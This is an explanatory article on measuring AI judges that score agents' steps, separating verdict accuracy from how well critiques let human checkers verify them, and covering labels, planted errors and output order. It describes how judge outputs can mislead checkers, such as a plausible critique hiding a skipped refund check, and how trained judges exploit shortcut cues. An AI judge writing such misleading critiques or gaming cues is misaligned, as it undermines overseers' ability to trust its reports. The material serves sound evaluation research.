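# Measuring an AI judge's accuracy and its legibility separately

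## What a written critique can add to a score

Large language models now check a good deal of the work that other models produce. For example, a company can give a second model, called an AI judge, the record of what its customer-service agent did and ask it to mark the mistakes. Some judges score only the final result, while others score each step. Researchers who use step scores to train models call the judges that produce them process reward models.

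Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe two main ways to build one. A discriminative judge takes the task $x$ and the steps so far, $s_{1:t}$, and returns a number $r_t$ for the latest step. A generative judge first writes a passage of criticism, $z_t$, and then computes the number from the task, the steps and that passage together:

$$z_t \sim p(z_t \mid x, s_{1:t}), \qquad r_t = h(x, s_{1:t}, z_t)$$

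A written critique might help in two ways. The score depends on it, so writing it may make the score more accurate, and reading it may help a person judge whether to believe the score. Nobody needs to read the critique if it only improves the score, and the judge could just as well score first and explain afterwards if it only helps the reader.

### A refund in six steps

An online shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and its agent must confirm that an item qualifies before paying. On 14 April a customer asks about returning some headphones. The agent then does the following:

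1. It finds the customer's account from his name and postcode.
2. It asks whether he wants a refund or a replacement. He wants a refund.
3. It opens the order: headphones, $80, delivered on 2 March.
4. It opens the returns policy, which gives the 30-day limit.
5. It refunds $80 to his card.
6. It tells him, truthfully, that the refund has gone through.

Step 5 is wrong because 43 days have passed. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of judges for customer-support agents, lists this kind of failure as a "skipped precondition". One of its two judges sees only the agent's goal and final answer. Such a judge would find little to object to here, because the customer asked for a refund and got one.

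A judge that works step by step gives each of the six steps a verdict, here "correct" or "wrong", and a critique of a sentence or two on what is right or wrong about the step. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement on simulated shop conversations and on data-science coding. Its judges saw the record only up to the step being judged, and wrote the critique before the verdict.

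People or an automatic procedure give each step a step label, which is the reference answer for that step. Here the label is "wrong" for step 5 and "correct" for the rest. The checker is the person who audits the verdicts, such as a supervisor with forty of these conversations to get through in a morning.

Judge accuracy is how well the verdicts match the step labels, and it is measured without a person. Legibility is how well the judge's output lets the checker check a verdict, and it is measured by whether she keeps the right verdicts and overturns the wrong ones. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check". They measured it by how accurately people short of time could judge solutions to school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get answers right,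 it became accurate, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Training for checkability kept the solutions legible but made the model less accurate than training only for correct answers. The study tested solutions rather than verdicts, but its result is a good reason not to assume that accuracy and legibility rise together.

### Four combinations of verdict and critique

Suppose the judge marks step 5 "wrong" and writes: "The headphones arrived on 2 March and today is 14 April. That is 43 days, and the policy allows 30." The verdict is accurate, and the critique is useful because the supervisor can confirm the verdict by looking at steps 3 and 4 and counting the days.

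Suppose the verdict is still "wrong" but the critique reads, "The agent should have shown more empathy before processing the refund." The verdict matches the step label, so it counts as accurate. But the supervisor sees a weak complaint about tone and may well overturn a correct verdict.

This second case is common. Human annotators reviewed 1,131 flags from the judges of Pisupati and colleagues. The judge had found a real error in 844 of them, but the annotators rated the reasoning as poor in 289 of those, about a third. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a larger gap for judges that had to notice when an answer relied on a replaced clause in a document. When any complaint about a faulty answer counted as a catch, one judge caught 62% of the faults and another 76%. When the judge also had to give the right reason, the figures fell to 33% and 24%, reversing the judges' ranking.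 The exact size of these drops is uncertain, since a human annotator agreed with the automatic scoring of reasons on only 35 of 50 replies.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, that had to choose the better of two sets of advertisements. Both chose correctly. However, o3 identified three of the four points that a human expert had listed as important, while o3-mini identified none of them and praised the use of emoji.

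In the third combination, the verdict is wrong and the critique exposes the mistake. The judge marks step 5 "correct" and writes: "Delivery was on 2 March and the refund on 14 April, which is inside the 30-day window." Anyone who counts the days can see the mistake, so the output is legible even though the verdict is inaccurate. Something similar can happen in school marking. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models analyse students' exam solutions and then score them. It examined 64 scores from Gemini 3 Pro that were at least two points away from the expert's. The largest group, 26 cases, involved differences in severity, with the model often giving partial credit where the human graders gave none. A judge can describe a student's error correctly and still deduct too few marks for it, and a teacher who reads the description can correct the score.

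The last combination is the dangerous one. The verdict is "correct" and the critique reads, "The agent identified the customer, reviewed the order and the policy, and confirmed that the item qualified before issuing the refund." All of this is true except the claim that the agent confirmed the item qualified. A supervisor in a hurry will probably accept the critique, because it gives no dates to check and sounds as if someone has already checked.

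### Why one overall number is not enough

A tempting shortcut is to give the judge's output to checkers and measure how often they end up with the right answer. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy, $k$ the share of right verdicts that checkers keep, and $c$ the share of wrong verdicts that they correct. Their final accuracy is then

$$A = a\,k + (1-a)\,c$$

If a judge is right 90% of the time and the checker accepts every verdict, $A = 0.90$ and the checker contributes nothing. $A$ is also 0.90 if the judge is right 80% of the time ($a = 0.80$) and the checker keeps every right verdict ($k = 1$) and corrects half of the wrong ones ($c = 0.5$). If adding critiques raises $A$ from 0.85 to 0.90, the rise could therefore come from $a$, $k$, $c$ or some mixture, and $A$ alone is not enough to tell which. Separating them requires an experiment that also shows checkers the same verdicts without the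 critiques.

In real data, $k$ and $c$ can move far in opposite directions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw the AI's predicted probabilities agreed with 75.8% of its correct predictions and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. For an AI that is right about 72% of the time, the formula gives both groups the same overall accuracy, roughly 65%.

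Asking readers how clear the critique was does not help either. A clarity rating doesn't use a step label, so it cannot measure accuracy. It also records readers' opinions of the text, whereas legibility depends on what they can do with it. The bad critique of the refund, which skims over the dates, would probably get a high clarity rating.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between ratings and performance by having 200 participants predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted charts. Five ratings, including understanding and helpfulness, correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but their correlations with how well people predicted were at most 0.24. Those correlations were somewhat stronger, up to 0.43, when the explanations were entirely correct, which is when a checker needs the least protection.

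Higher ratings can even go with less accurate judgments. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Half were wrong. Some participants also saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it produces before it answers. Their judgments were right 55.8% of the time when they rated the trace helpful and 66.7% of the time when they rated it unhelpful.

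### Precision, recall and the flagging threshold

Plain accuracy is a poor summary of step-by-step label matching when most steps are fine. A judge that marked all six refund steps "correct" would match five of the six labels and miss the only error.

Suppose instead that a judge rates 200 steps, 40 of them labeled wrong, for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 4. The tester chooses the minimum score at which a step counts as flagged. The table uses invented counts to show the results of three different minimums applied to the same judge's scores.

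| Flag a step when its score is | Wrong steps flagged (of 40) | Correct steps flagged (of 160) | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 83% | 50% | 2.5% | 0.63 |
| 3 or more | 32 | 24 | 57% | 80% | 15% | 0.67 |
| 2 or more | 38 | 80 | 32% | 95% | 50% | 0.48 |

Precision is the share of flags that are on wrong steps, which is 32 of 56 in the middle row. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, 32 of 40. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that it flags, 24 of 160. Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either is low. F1 does not count the correct steps that the judge passes, so adding more of them would not change it.

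Two judges can have similar precision even though one finds many more errors. Among the flags Pisupati and colleagues collected, 84% of those from GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort and 87% of those from Qwen3 marked real errors, but GPT-OSS-120B found 362 errors and Qwen3 found 216. GPT-OSS-120B therefore had higher recall, but neither judge's exact recall is known because the annotators reviewed only flagged steps.

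Recall nearly doubles and the false-alarm rate rises twentyfold from the top row of the table to the bottom. Only the judge's flagging threshold, meaning how readily it calls a step wrong, has changed. Its discrimination, the ability to tell wrong steps from correct ones, is the same in all three rows.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. For this judge it is 0.88. Flagging steps by coin flip would match the top row's recall of 50%, but it would also flag half of the correct steps, and its area would be 0.5.

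Confusing a judge's skill with its threshold for flagging errors leads to bad diagnoses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five AI judges review restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied how elaborately each recommendation described its own checking. When the review excerpts did not name their restaurants, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no description to 0.70 with the most elaborate one. The drop came from false alarms on good recommendations, which rose from 39% to 60% as the judges became readier to flag errors. They caught at least 99% of the planted errors throughout, which left almost no room to detect an improvement in skill, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the threshold shifted than that skill stayed the same. The threshold can also shift the other way. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which compared 20 models with human labels on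 agents' steps, reports a lean toward approving the steps.

Comparing two judges at whatever thresholds they happen to use can mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge that responds more often to real changes at its default setting can be worse at every matched setting. The paper recommends asking each judge for a graded verdict and applying the threshold afterwards. The area under the curve avoids this problem, but two models with the same area can operate at very different thresholds, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) points out. A usable report therefore gives the area together with recall and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

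The same counts apply to the checker, except that she reviews verdicts instead of steps and raises a flag when she rejects one. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI judge of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Both figures are necessary. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that people found something to criticise in 78% of a model's answers when they had AI critiques, against 54% without. That rise alone could mean that people noticed more real flaws or just that they were more willing to complain.

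The study by Palod and colleagues shows what the second figure adds. Participants who saw the reasoning trace and participants who saw arguments for and against the answer were equally accurate, at 60.4%. The trace group accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones; the other group accepted 67.7% and 46.9%. The gap between the two acceptance rates is about 21 points in both groups, against 6 points for people who saw no explanation. These figures are rough, with 25 participants in each group, but both kinds of explanation appear to have helped people tell right from wrong by about the same amount, and the trace also appears to have made them readier to accept any answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved discrimination, which their figures don't seem to support.

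## The step labels that judges are scored against

Precision, recall and the area under the curve are all computed as if the step labels were correct. That assumption is safe in the refund example, because anyone can count 43 days, but in most agent runs it is harder to say which steps were wrong. Benchmark builders can ask people to mark every step, restart the agent from a step many times and count how often it succeeds, or insert an error at a known step. These methods don't measure quite the same thing, and a judge can score well against one kind of label and badly against another.

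### Asking people to mark each step

For *AgentProcessBench*, human experts labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. Five models had each attempted the same 200 tasks, which covered factual questions, web research, tool calls and customer service. Every step received one of three labels:

- **+1** for a step that is correct and moves the task forward.
- **0** for a reasonable step that achieves little, such as requesting a valid web page that turns out to be down.
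- **−1** for a step that is wrong or counterproductive, such as misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action unchanged.

Without the 0, annotators would have to call honest exploration either progress or a mistake.

The benchmark also gives −1 to every later step that depends on a wrong step, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to a part of the task that doesn't rely on it. In the refund example, step 5 gets −1 for paying out too late. Step 6, the truthful message that the refund has gone through, probably gets −1 too, although it is correct on its own. A judge that hasn't been given this rule will lose marks for sensible verdicts on such steps.

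Carrying errors forward also means that a judge can match many labels by finding one error. If an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 15 and never recovers, a judge that spots the error and follows the rule matches twelve labels. *AgentProcessBench* therefore also reports how often a judge finds the right first error, or correctly finds none. The best of its 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the step labels but did this in only 65.8% of runs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) defines its labels by the first error alone, because the meaning of "correct" can become ambiguous after it.

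Two experts labeled each run independently and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Before the discussion they agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. Kappa discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the annotators had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. The two published figures imply that $p_e$ is about 0.53, which is high because most of the labels are +1.

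### Whether model suggestions shaped the labels

Pilot studies showed that people labeled steps inconsistently on the harder tasks, such as web research and customer service. The researchers therefore gave the experts official solutions and step annotations from three models, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and told them to verify every step themselves. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 are also among the judges the benchmark scores.

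*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which people who saw a model's suggestions shifted their labels toward those suggestions. Scoring models against the shifted labels raised F1 by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The tasks were subjective, though, and suggestions probably have less influence on an expert who can look up a fact such as a delivery date.

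*AgentProcessBench* replies that the final labels matched the three models' labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. This rules out wholesale copying, but it is weak evidence about anchoring, in which the models' labels shift the experts' labels from what they would otherwise have been. A 70% match is a sign of considerable influence if unaided experts would have matched the model on 60% of steps, but of no influence if they would have matched it on 70% anyway.

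In a later, more informative check, a separate group relabeled 100 randomly chosen runs without seeing the model annotations and agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps. That is five points below the original agreement between annotators, and either the missing annotations or the change of people could explain the gap. It would help to know whether the original labels match the models' annotations more often than the new labels do on the steps where the two sets differ.

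The judges' ranking is some evidence against strong anchoring, which should have favored the models that wrote the suggestions. Gemini 3 Flash supplied no annotations, yet it scored well above GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which matched 70.1% and 71.4% of step labels without extended reasoning. Some anchoring on the hard tasks still seems likely, and a one- or two-point lead on this benchmark shouldn't count for much.

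A simple precaution is to show annotators the model's output only after they have recorded a first judgment, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did for a different labeling task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and banned language models while people produced 67,264 labels for agents operating a computer. Two people working independently still agreed with kappas between 0.847 and 0.987, but their questions were more concrete, such as which subgoal a step was aimed at and whether the step completed it.

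### What disagreement does to a judge's score

Agreement can be much lower. In a pilot study for *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three computer-science students inspected 1,373 steps from 50 failed runs and had to cite explicit evidence for every error they marked. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two annotators, was 0.538. It fell to 0.378 when they judged whether each error was later repaired, continued to affect the run or lay dormant.

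These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.767 for *AgentProcessBench*, because the pilot used only failed runs and a simple error-or-not label, and its description mentions no model suggestions. Still, the figures suggest that careful people working on their own often disagree about which steps of a long run are wrong. The pilot kept an error only if all three students had marked it, so a judge that flagged a real mistake marked by only two of them would be scored as raising a false alarm.

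Annotators can agree more when asked only where a run went wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for the position of the first mistake. Qi and colleagues report agreement on the step responsible for a failure of 0.91 on customer-service runs and 0.67 on coding runs in their main benchmark. But their annotators saw suggestions from three models, and the coding figure leaves out 24 of 110 runs because no two people had chosen the same step.

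Label noise puts a ceiling on measured accuracy. Suppose each step is either correct or wrong, a judge is truly right on a share $a$ of steps, and the labels are wrong on a share $e$. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The second term counts the steps where the judge and the label are both wrong, which the benchmark scores as matches. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90% and a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 74%. The wrong labels lower both scores and narrow the gap between the judges from 20 points to 16.

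Annotators' mistakes are often not independent of the judge's. If annotators rely on a model that resembles the judge, the faulty labels will tend to fall on steps that the judge also gets wrong. If all of them do, the judge that is right 80% of the time scores 90%. Collecting more labels in the same way would not remove this bias.

Label noise distorts a judge's measured accuracy especially when errors are rare. Only about 500 of the roughly 5,000 step labels in CUAStepBench mark errors. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this benchmark for *SeekJudge*, a judge for computer-use agents. In a hypothetical benchmark with 5,000 steps, 500 of them truly wrong, suppose annotators find all 500 errors but also mark 2% of the 4,500 correct steps as wrong, adding 90 false labels. A perfect judge would then have a measured recall of 500 out of 590, or 85%.

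A person's score against the same labels is a better benchmark for a judge than 100%. Wan and colleagues report that a human expert reached an F1 of 82.2 on whether whole runs succeeded, against 77.9 for the best judge they tested. That judge is about 22 points below a perfect score but only about four below the expert. On whether a step makes progress, Wang and colleagues report 94.1 for people and 74.7 for their top judge (in F1 averaged over the two possible answers), so the gap between the judge and people accounts for about 19 of the 25 points it falls short of 100. A judge could still outscore a person, since consensus labels can be better than any one person's.

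### Running the agent on from a step

The continuation method labels steps by counting successful outcomes instead of relying on opinion. To measure the value of step 5 of the refund, a tester would restore the task to the point just before that step, let the agent finish many times and record how often it handles the request properly. The tester would then do the same from just after step 5.

If $N$ continuations start from one point and $r_i$ is 1 when continuation $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the estimated chance of success and its standard error are

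$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat V) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat V(1-\hat V)}{N}}$$

The step value is the change from before the step to after it. With $N$ fresh continuations on each side,

$$\hat A = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat A) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat V_{\text{after}}(1-\hat V_{\text{after}}) + \hat V_{\text{before}}(1-\hat V_{\text{before}})}{N}}$$

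Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call this quantity the step's advantage and give an example from a geometry problem. The model wondered whether it had misplaced one point, found a sign error, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose from about 52% to about 94%. With 50 continuations on each side, the standard error of that 42-point rise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06 + 0.52 \times 0.48}{50}} \approx 0.078$$

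The 95% interval therefore runs from about 27 to 57 points. With 8 continuations, as in an early system called Math-Shepherd, it would run from about 4 to 80. Small effects take many continuations to measure. When the chance of success is near 50%, estimating a step's value to within 5 points takes nearly 800 on each side of the step. Du and colleagues used 50 and pooled neighboring steps, looking for lasting jumps in the chance of success instead of testing each step separately.

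Many systems then turn the estimate into a label. *Athena* (2025) distinguishes soft labels, which keep the share of continuations that reach the right answer, from hard labels, which mark a step correct if at least one continuation does. *SCAN* (2025) uses hard labels.

The hard rule becomes more lenient as the sample grows. If a step is wrong but the model recovers from it 10% of the time, the step has a 57% chance of being labeled "correct" with 8 continuations and over 99% with 50. The rule can also mislabel a correct step. If the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed, all 8 will fail about two-thirds of the time and the step will be labeled "wrong". Sampling more continuations gives a better estimate of a step's value, but that value doesn't establish whether the step is correct.

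The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. *SCAN* attributes much of the labels' noise to that model's limitations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how a model that reflects on its work can repair an earlier mistake, which makes the mistaken step look better than it was.

Agents are harder to test in practice because the tester has to restore their whole environment as well as the text so far. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. The saved copies looked identical to the originals, but runs restarted from them diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies had omitted the current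 position in the random-number sequence, and saving it removed every divergence.

The restored copies all agreed, so comparing them would not have exposed the fault. Estimates of step value would have been unaffected in this test, because the final grade never changed. But the test used a scripted agent that retried failed calls, and a language model might react differently if the tool failure changed.

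### Correct steps with no value and harmless wrong steps

A step can be necessary and still have no measured value. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. The model must work out one part of the expression to get the answer, but it would have done that anyway, so its chance of success is the same before and after the step.

A step can also be wrong without doing harm. Qi and colleagues describe an agent that counts four search results as two but never uses the count. Their annotators found 331 errors in the 50 pilot runs, excluding the one error in each run that caused the failure. The agents later repaired 205 of them (61.9%), 104 persisted to the end, and 22 (6.6%) were dormant, like the miscount.

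The table compares correctness, step value and the label that *AgentProcessBench* would probably give.

| Step | Correct on its own? | Effect on the chance of success | Probable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund agent opens the order | Yes | Almost none, since it would nearly always do this | +1 |
| It pays the refund after 43 days | No | Large drop | −1 |
| It truthfully reports the payment | Yes | None, since the task has already failed | −1 |
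| A search agent miscounts results and never uses the count | No | None | 0 |

The last label follows from the benchmark's instructions to judges, which allow a 0 for a false statement that nothing later relies on. Rahman and colleagues presumably wouldn't call the miscount an error, because their definition requires a decision that takes the task off any path to a solution. So a judge that marks the miscount "wrong" is right under one scheme but raises a false alarm under another.

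Du and colleagues tested directly whether judges can tell which steps matter. They had four Qwen models rate the importance of each step in mathematical solutions written by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They defined a step's actual importance as the change in the solver's chance of reaching the answer it gave, right or wrong, and measured this from 50 continuations per step. They then compared the ratings with these measurements. The "legibility" in their title means readable reasoning, not how well a person can check a verdict.

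Only about 2% of steps changed that chance substantially, so random guessing gets about 0.02 on the main score, the area under the precision-recall curve. The measured importance was noisy, so the researchers estimated a ceiling for the score by using half of the continuations to predict labels derived from the other half.

The best judge without special training reached about a ninth of the ceiling on the main problem sets and a sixth on a new one. Training judges on measured importance helped, but unevenly. On the main problem sets, the trained judges scored 0.28 to 0.30 for solutions that ended in a wrong answer, against a ceiling of about 0.6. For solutions that ended in a right answer, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51 to 0.64. The higher scores may partly reflect an easy cue, since the step that gives a wrong answer is often the consequential one.

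The judges were fairly small models, and stronger ones might do better. But the smallest trained judge did about as well as the largest on the main problem sets, which suggests that the text lacks some of the information a judge needs. In the geometry problem, an earlier step in which the model also suspected a mistake and decided to recheck had no effect. A step's value depends on what the solver would have done without it, which the judge can't see in the text. A low score against continuation labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge is bad at spotting mistakes.

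### Planting errors at known places

Planting an error avoids both disagreements between annotators and the need to run many continuations. *Who&When Pro* (2026) started with successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, caused a mistake at that step by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, and then let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the data, *Who&When Pro* kept a run only if the mistake turned success into failure. This left 12,326 failed runs in which the decisive step is known and its effect has been demonstrated.

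This filter deliberately leaves out harmless errors. A more serious problem is that planted errors may not look like the ones agents make unprompted, so a judge could spot them without recognizing the mistake itself.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, checked for this with a simple text classifier. The classifier scored each step by its words, without seeing the task or any other step, and picked the highest-scoring one. On 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based household games, it found the planted error every time. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, found it in 58.8% of them. In a second system, smolagents, the classifier found 95.2% of the errors across 3,276 runs using only the agents' written reasoning.

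ALFAgent had another clue to where the planted error was. The agent's written reasoning stopped at that step in 310 of the 311 runs, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was 99.7% accurate without using the reasoning's content.

Judges trained on these labels scored between 99.7% and 100%. Xu and Gao then left the error where it was and filled the empty reasoning fields after it with plausible text. The trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training and had mediocre scores to begin with, lost at most 9 points. On this benchmark, only the trained judges had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

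It is unclear what the classifier picked up from the words. The planted steps may carry traces of the added instruction, or they may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it without context. Either way, finding them does not require comparing steps. Finding the mistaken refund does, because a line saying that the agent paid $80 to the customer's card reads the same on day 12 as on day 43, and only steps 3 and 4 show that the payment was wrong.

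Two judges can rank differently on natural errors than on planted ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier reading one turn at a time each located 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Differences in subject matter may explain part of the reversal, since all the coding failures were planted. But anyone who plans to use a judge on real runs should want its score on natural errors reported separately, next to the score of a classifier that reads one step at a time.

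## Measuring whether a critique makes the score more accurate

A tester who has step labels can run the same judge on the same steps with and without critiques, and see which verdicts match the labels more often. A critique can change the verdict only if the judge writes the critique first, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it.

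### Three output orders

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compare three arrangements: verdict only, critique then verdict, and verdict then critique. Write $q$ for the instructions, which differ slightly between the three, and keep $r_t$ for the verdict and $z_t$ for the critique:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{verdict only:}\quad & r_t \sim p(r_t \mid x, s_{1:t}, q_0)\\
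\text{verdict then critique:}\quad & r_t \sim p(r_t \mid x, s_{1:t}, q_1), \quad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid x, s_{1:t}, q_1, r_t)\\
\text{critique then verdict:}\quad & z_t \sim p(z_t \mid x, s_{1:t}, q_2), \quad r_t \sim p(r_t \mid x, s_{1:t}, q_2, z_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The verdict depends on $z_t$ only in the last line. On step 5 of the refund, a judge that writes its critique first can write down the two dates, calculate that they are 43 days apart, and use that count in its verdict. A judge that gives its verdict first must choose "correct" or "wrong" before writing any of this, so even if it then writes the same critique word for word, the critique can't affect the verdict.

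The verdict-first run is the key control because its prompt, like the critique-first prompt, requests both a verdict and a critique. If the critique-first run is more accurate, the text before the verdict caused the improvement. A comparison with the verdict-only run can't isolate the effect of that text because the request also differs, and an instruction to justify each verdict could by itself make a judge more or less likely to flag a step.

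The control covers only the moment of judging, so if a developer trained the model to write critiques, that training may have changed its verdicts in every arrangement. The control also fails when one call covers several steps, because the critique of step 1 then comes before the verdict on step 2. Each step should therefore get its own call. An earlier question in a prompt can have a sizeable effect on later ratings. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a model rated explanations of why a request had been denied. Its ratings of overall quality had an area under the curve of 0.94 when the same prompt first asked whether the explanation's advice would work, and 0.89 when quality was the only question.

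### Extra computation and hidden reasoning

A judge that writes a critique first also does more computing before its verdict, since every token takes another pass through the network. To find out whether the computing alone explains a gain, the tester can spend the same amount on several verdict-only runs and take a majority vote. If each run is right 80% of the time and the runs make independent mistakes, a vote of three is right with probability

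$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Voting gains less in practice, because a judge tends to repeat its mistake on the same step. Even when voting uses as much computation as a critique, the separate runs can't build on one another, while the end of a critique can use what the beginning worked out. To isolate the effect of the critique's content, a tester could put an equally long critique of a different step before the verdict.

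Many current models also reason privately before they answer. A "verdict-only" reply from such a model may follow thousands of hidden tokens, in which case the order of the visible parts hardly matters. Published settings don't always show how much private reasoning the model did. The language-model judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) returned a verdict and an explanation, with the amount of reasoning left at each vendor's default, which was "medium" for two of the judges and undocumented for the service that ran the third.

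To test output order cleanly, the tester should switch private reasoning off. A separate condition, with private reasoning on but hidden from the reader, is also useful. If hidden reasoning followed by a bare verdict is as accurate as a critique followed by a verdict, the judge doesn't need reader-facing text to score well, and the only reason to show critiques would be to help the checker.

| Arm | Written before the verdict | Shown to the reader | What it tests |
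|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Nothing | Verdict | The baseline |
| Verdict then critique | Nothing | Both | Whether asking for a critique changes the verdict |
| Critique then verdict | Critique | Both | Whether writing it first changes the verdict |
| Vote over verdict-only runs | Nothing | Verdict | Whether extra computation is enough |
| Hidden reasoning | Private reasoning | Verdict | Whether the text has to be visible |

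### Scoring the first error

The precision, recall and area under the curve described earlier all work for comparing these arms, but many studies of step judges instead use the score from a mathematics benchmark. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve models, and the judge must name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions, and the benchmark keeps a solution only if three of at most five experts gave the same answer. This rule excluded about 30% of solutions, so the benchmark leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest to settle.

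Checking only the final answers would have missed many mistakes. Among the Olympiad-level solutions that reached the right answer, the experts found a mistake in the reasoning in 32% of those from one source of problems and 52% of those from another.

ProcessBench's F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, rather than of precision and recall. The first, $a_e$, is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge correctly identifies the first error. The second, $a_c$, is the share of flawless solutions that the judge passes.

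$$F1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, list both parts for a range of judges. One that its developers had trained on human step labels found the first error in 35.7% of flawed solutions from the OlympiadBench problems and passed 87.3% of the flawless ones:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 35.7 \times 87.3}{35.7 + 87.3} = 50.7$$

First-error accuracy is simpler. It is the share of all solutions on which the judge gives the right answer, whether that is the step with the first error or "no error". *AgentProcessBench* uses it for agents. The score depends on how many of the solutions are flawless. A judge that never flagged an error would be right on the 1,179 flawless solutions in ProcessBench, which would give it a first-error accuracy of 35% and an F1 of zero.

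One judge can do better than another on one of the two scores and worse on the other. Pisano and Navigli retrained the same base model on the same source of labels, this time to predict a graded score. On the OlympiadBench problems, the new version found 48.4% of first errors but passed only 56.0% of flawless solutions. Its F1 was slightly higher, at 52.0, but its first-error accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.0% because 661 of the 1,000 solutions are flawed. Most of the change was in the flagging threshold, which neither summary score shows, so a report on critiques should give $a_e$ and $a_c$ separately.

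Small changes in the false-alarm rate greatly affect both scores, because one false alarm can make the judge wrong about a whole solution. Suppose a judge assesses each step independently, flagging 80% of wrong steps and 5% of correct ones. It passes a flawless eight-step solution with probability $0.95^8 = 0.66$. If the first error is at step 5, the judge must pass four correct steps and then catch the error, which has probability $0.95^4 \times 0.8 = 0.65$. Its F1 is about 66. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% would raise that to about 79, even if the judge still flagged only 80% of wrong steps.

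Judges that give each step a number need a cutoff to compute these scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. A critique may shift all of a judge's numbers up or down, and with a fixed cutoff, that shift alone can make the critique look helpful or harmful. Choosing each arm's cutoff on data separate from the test set avoids this.

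### Scoring numerical step values

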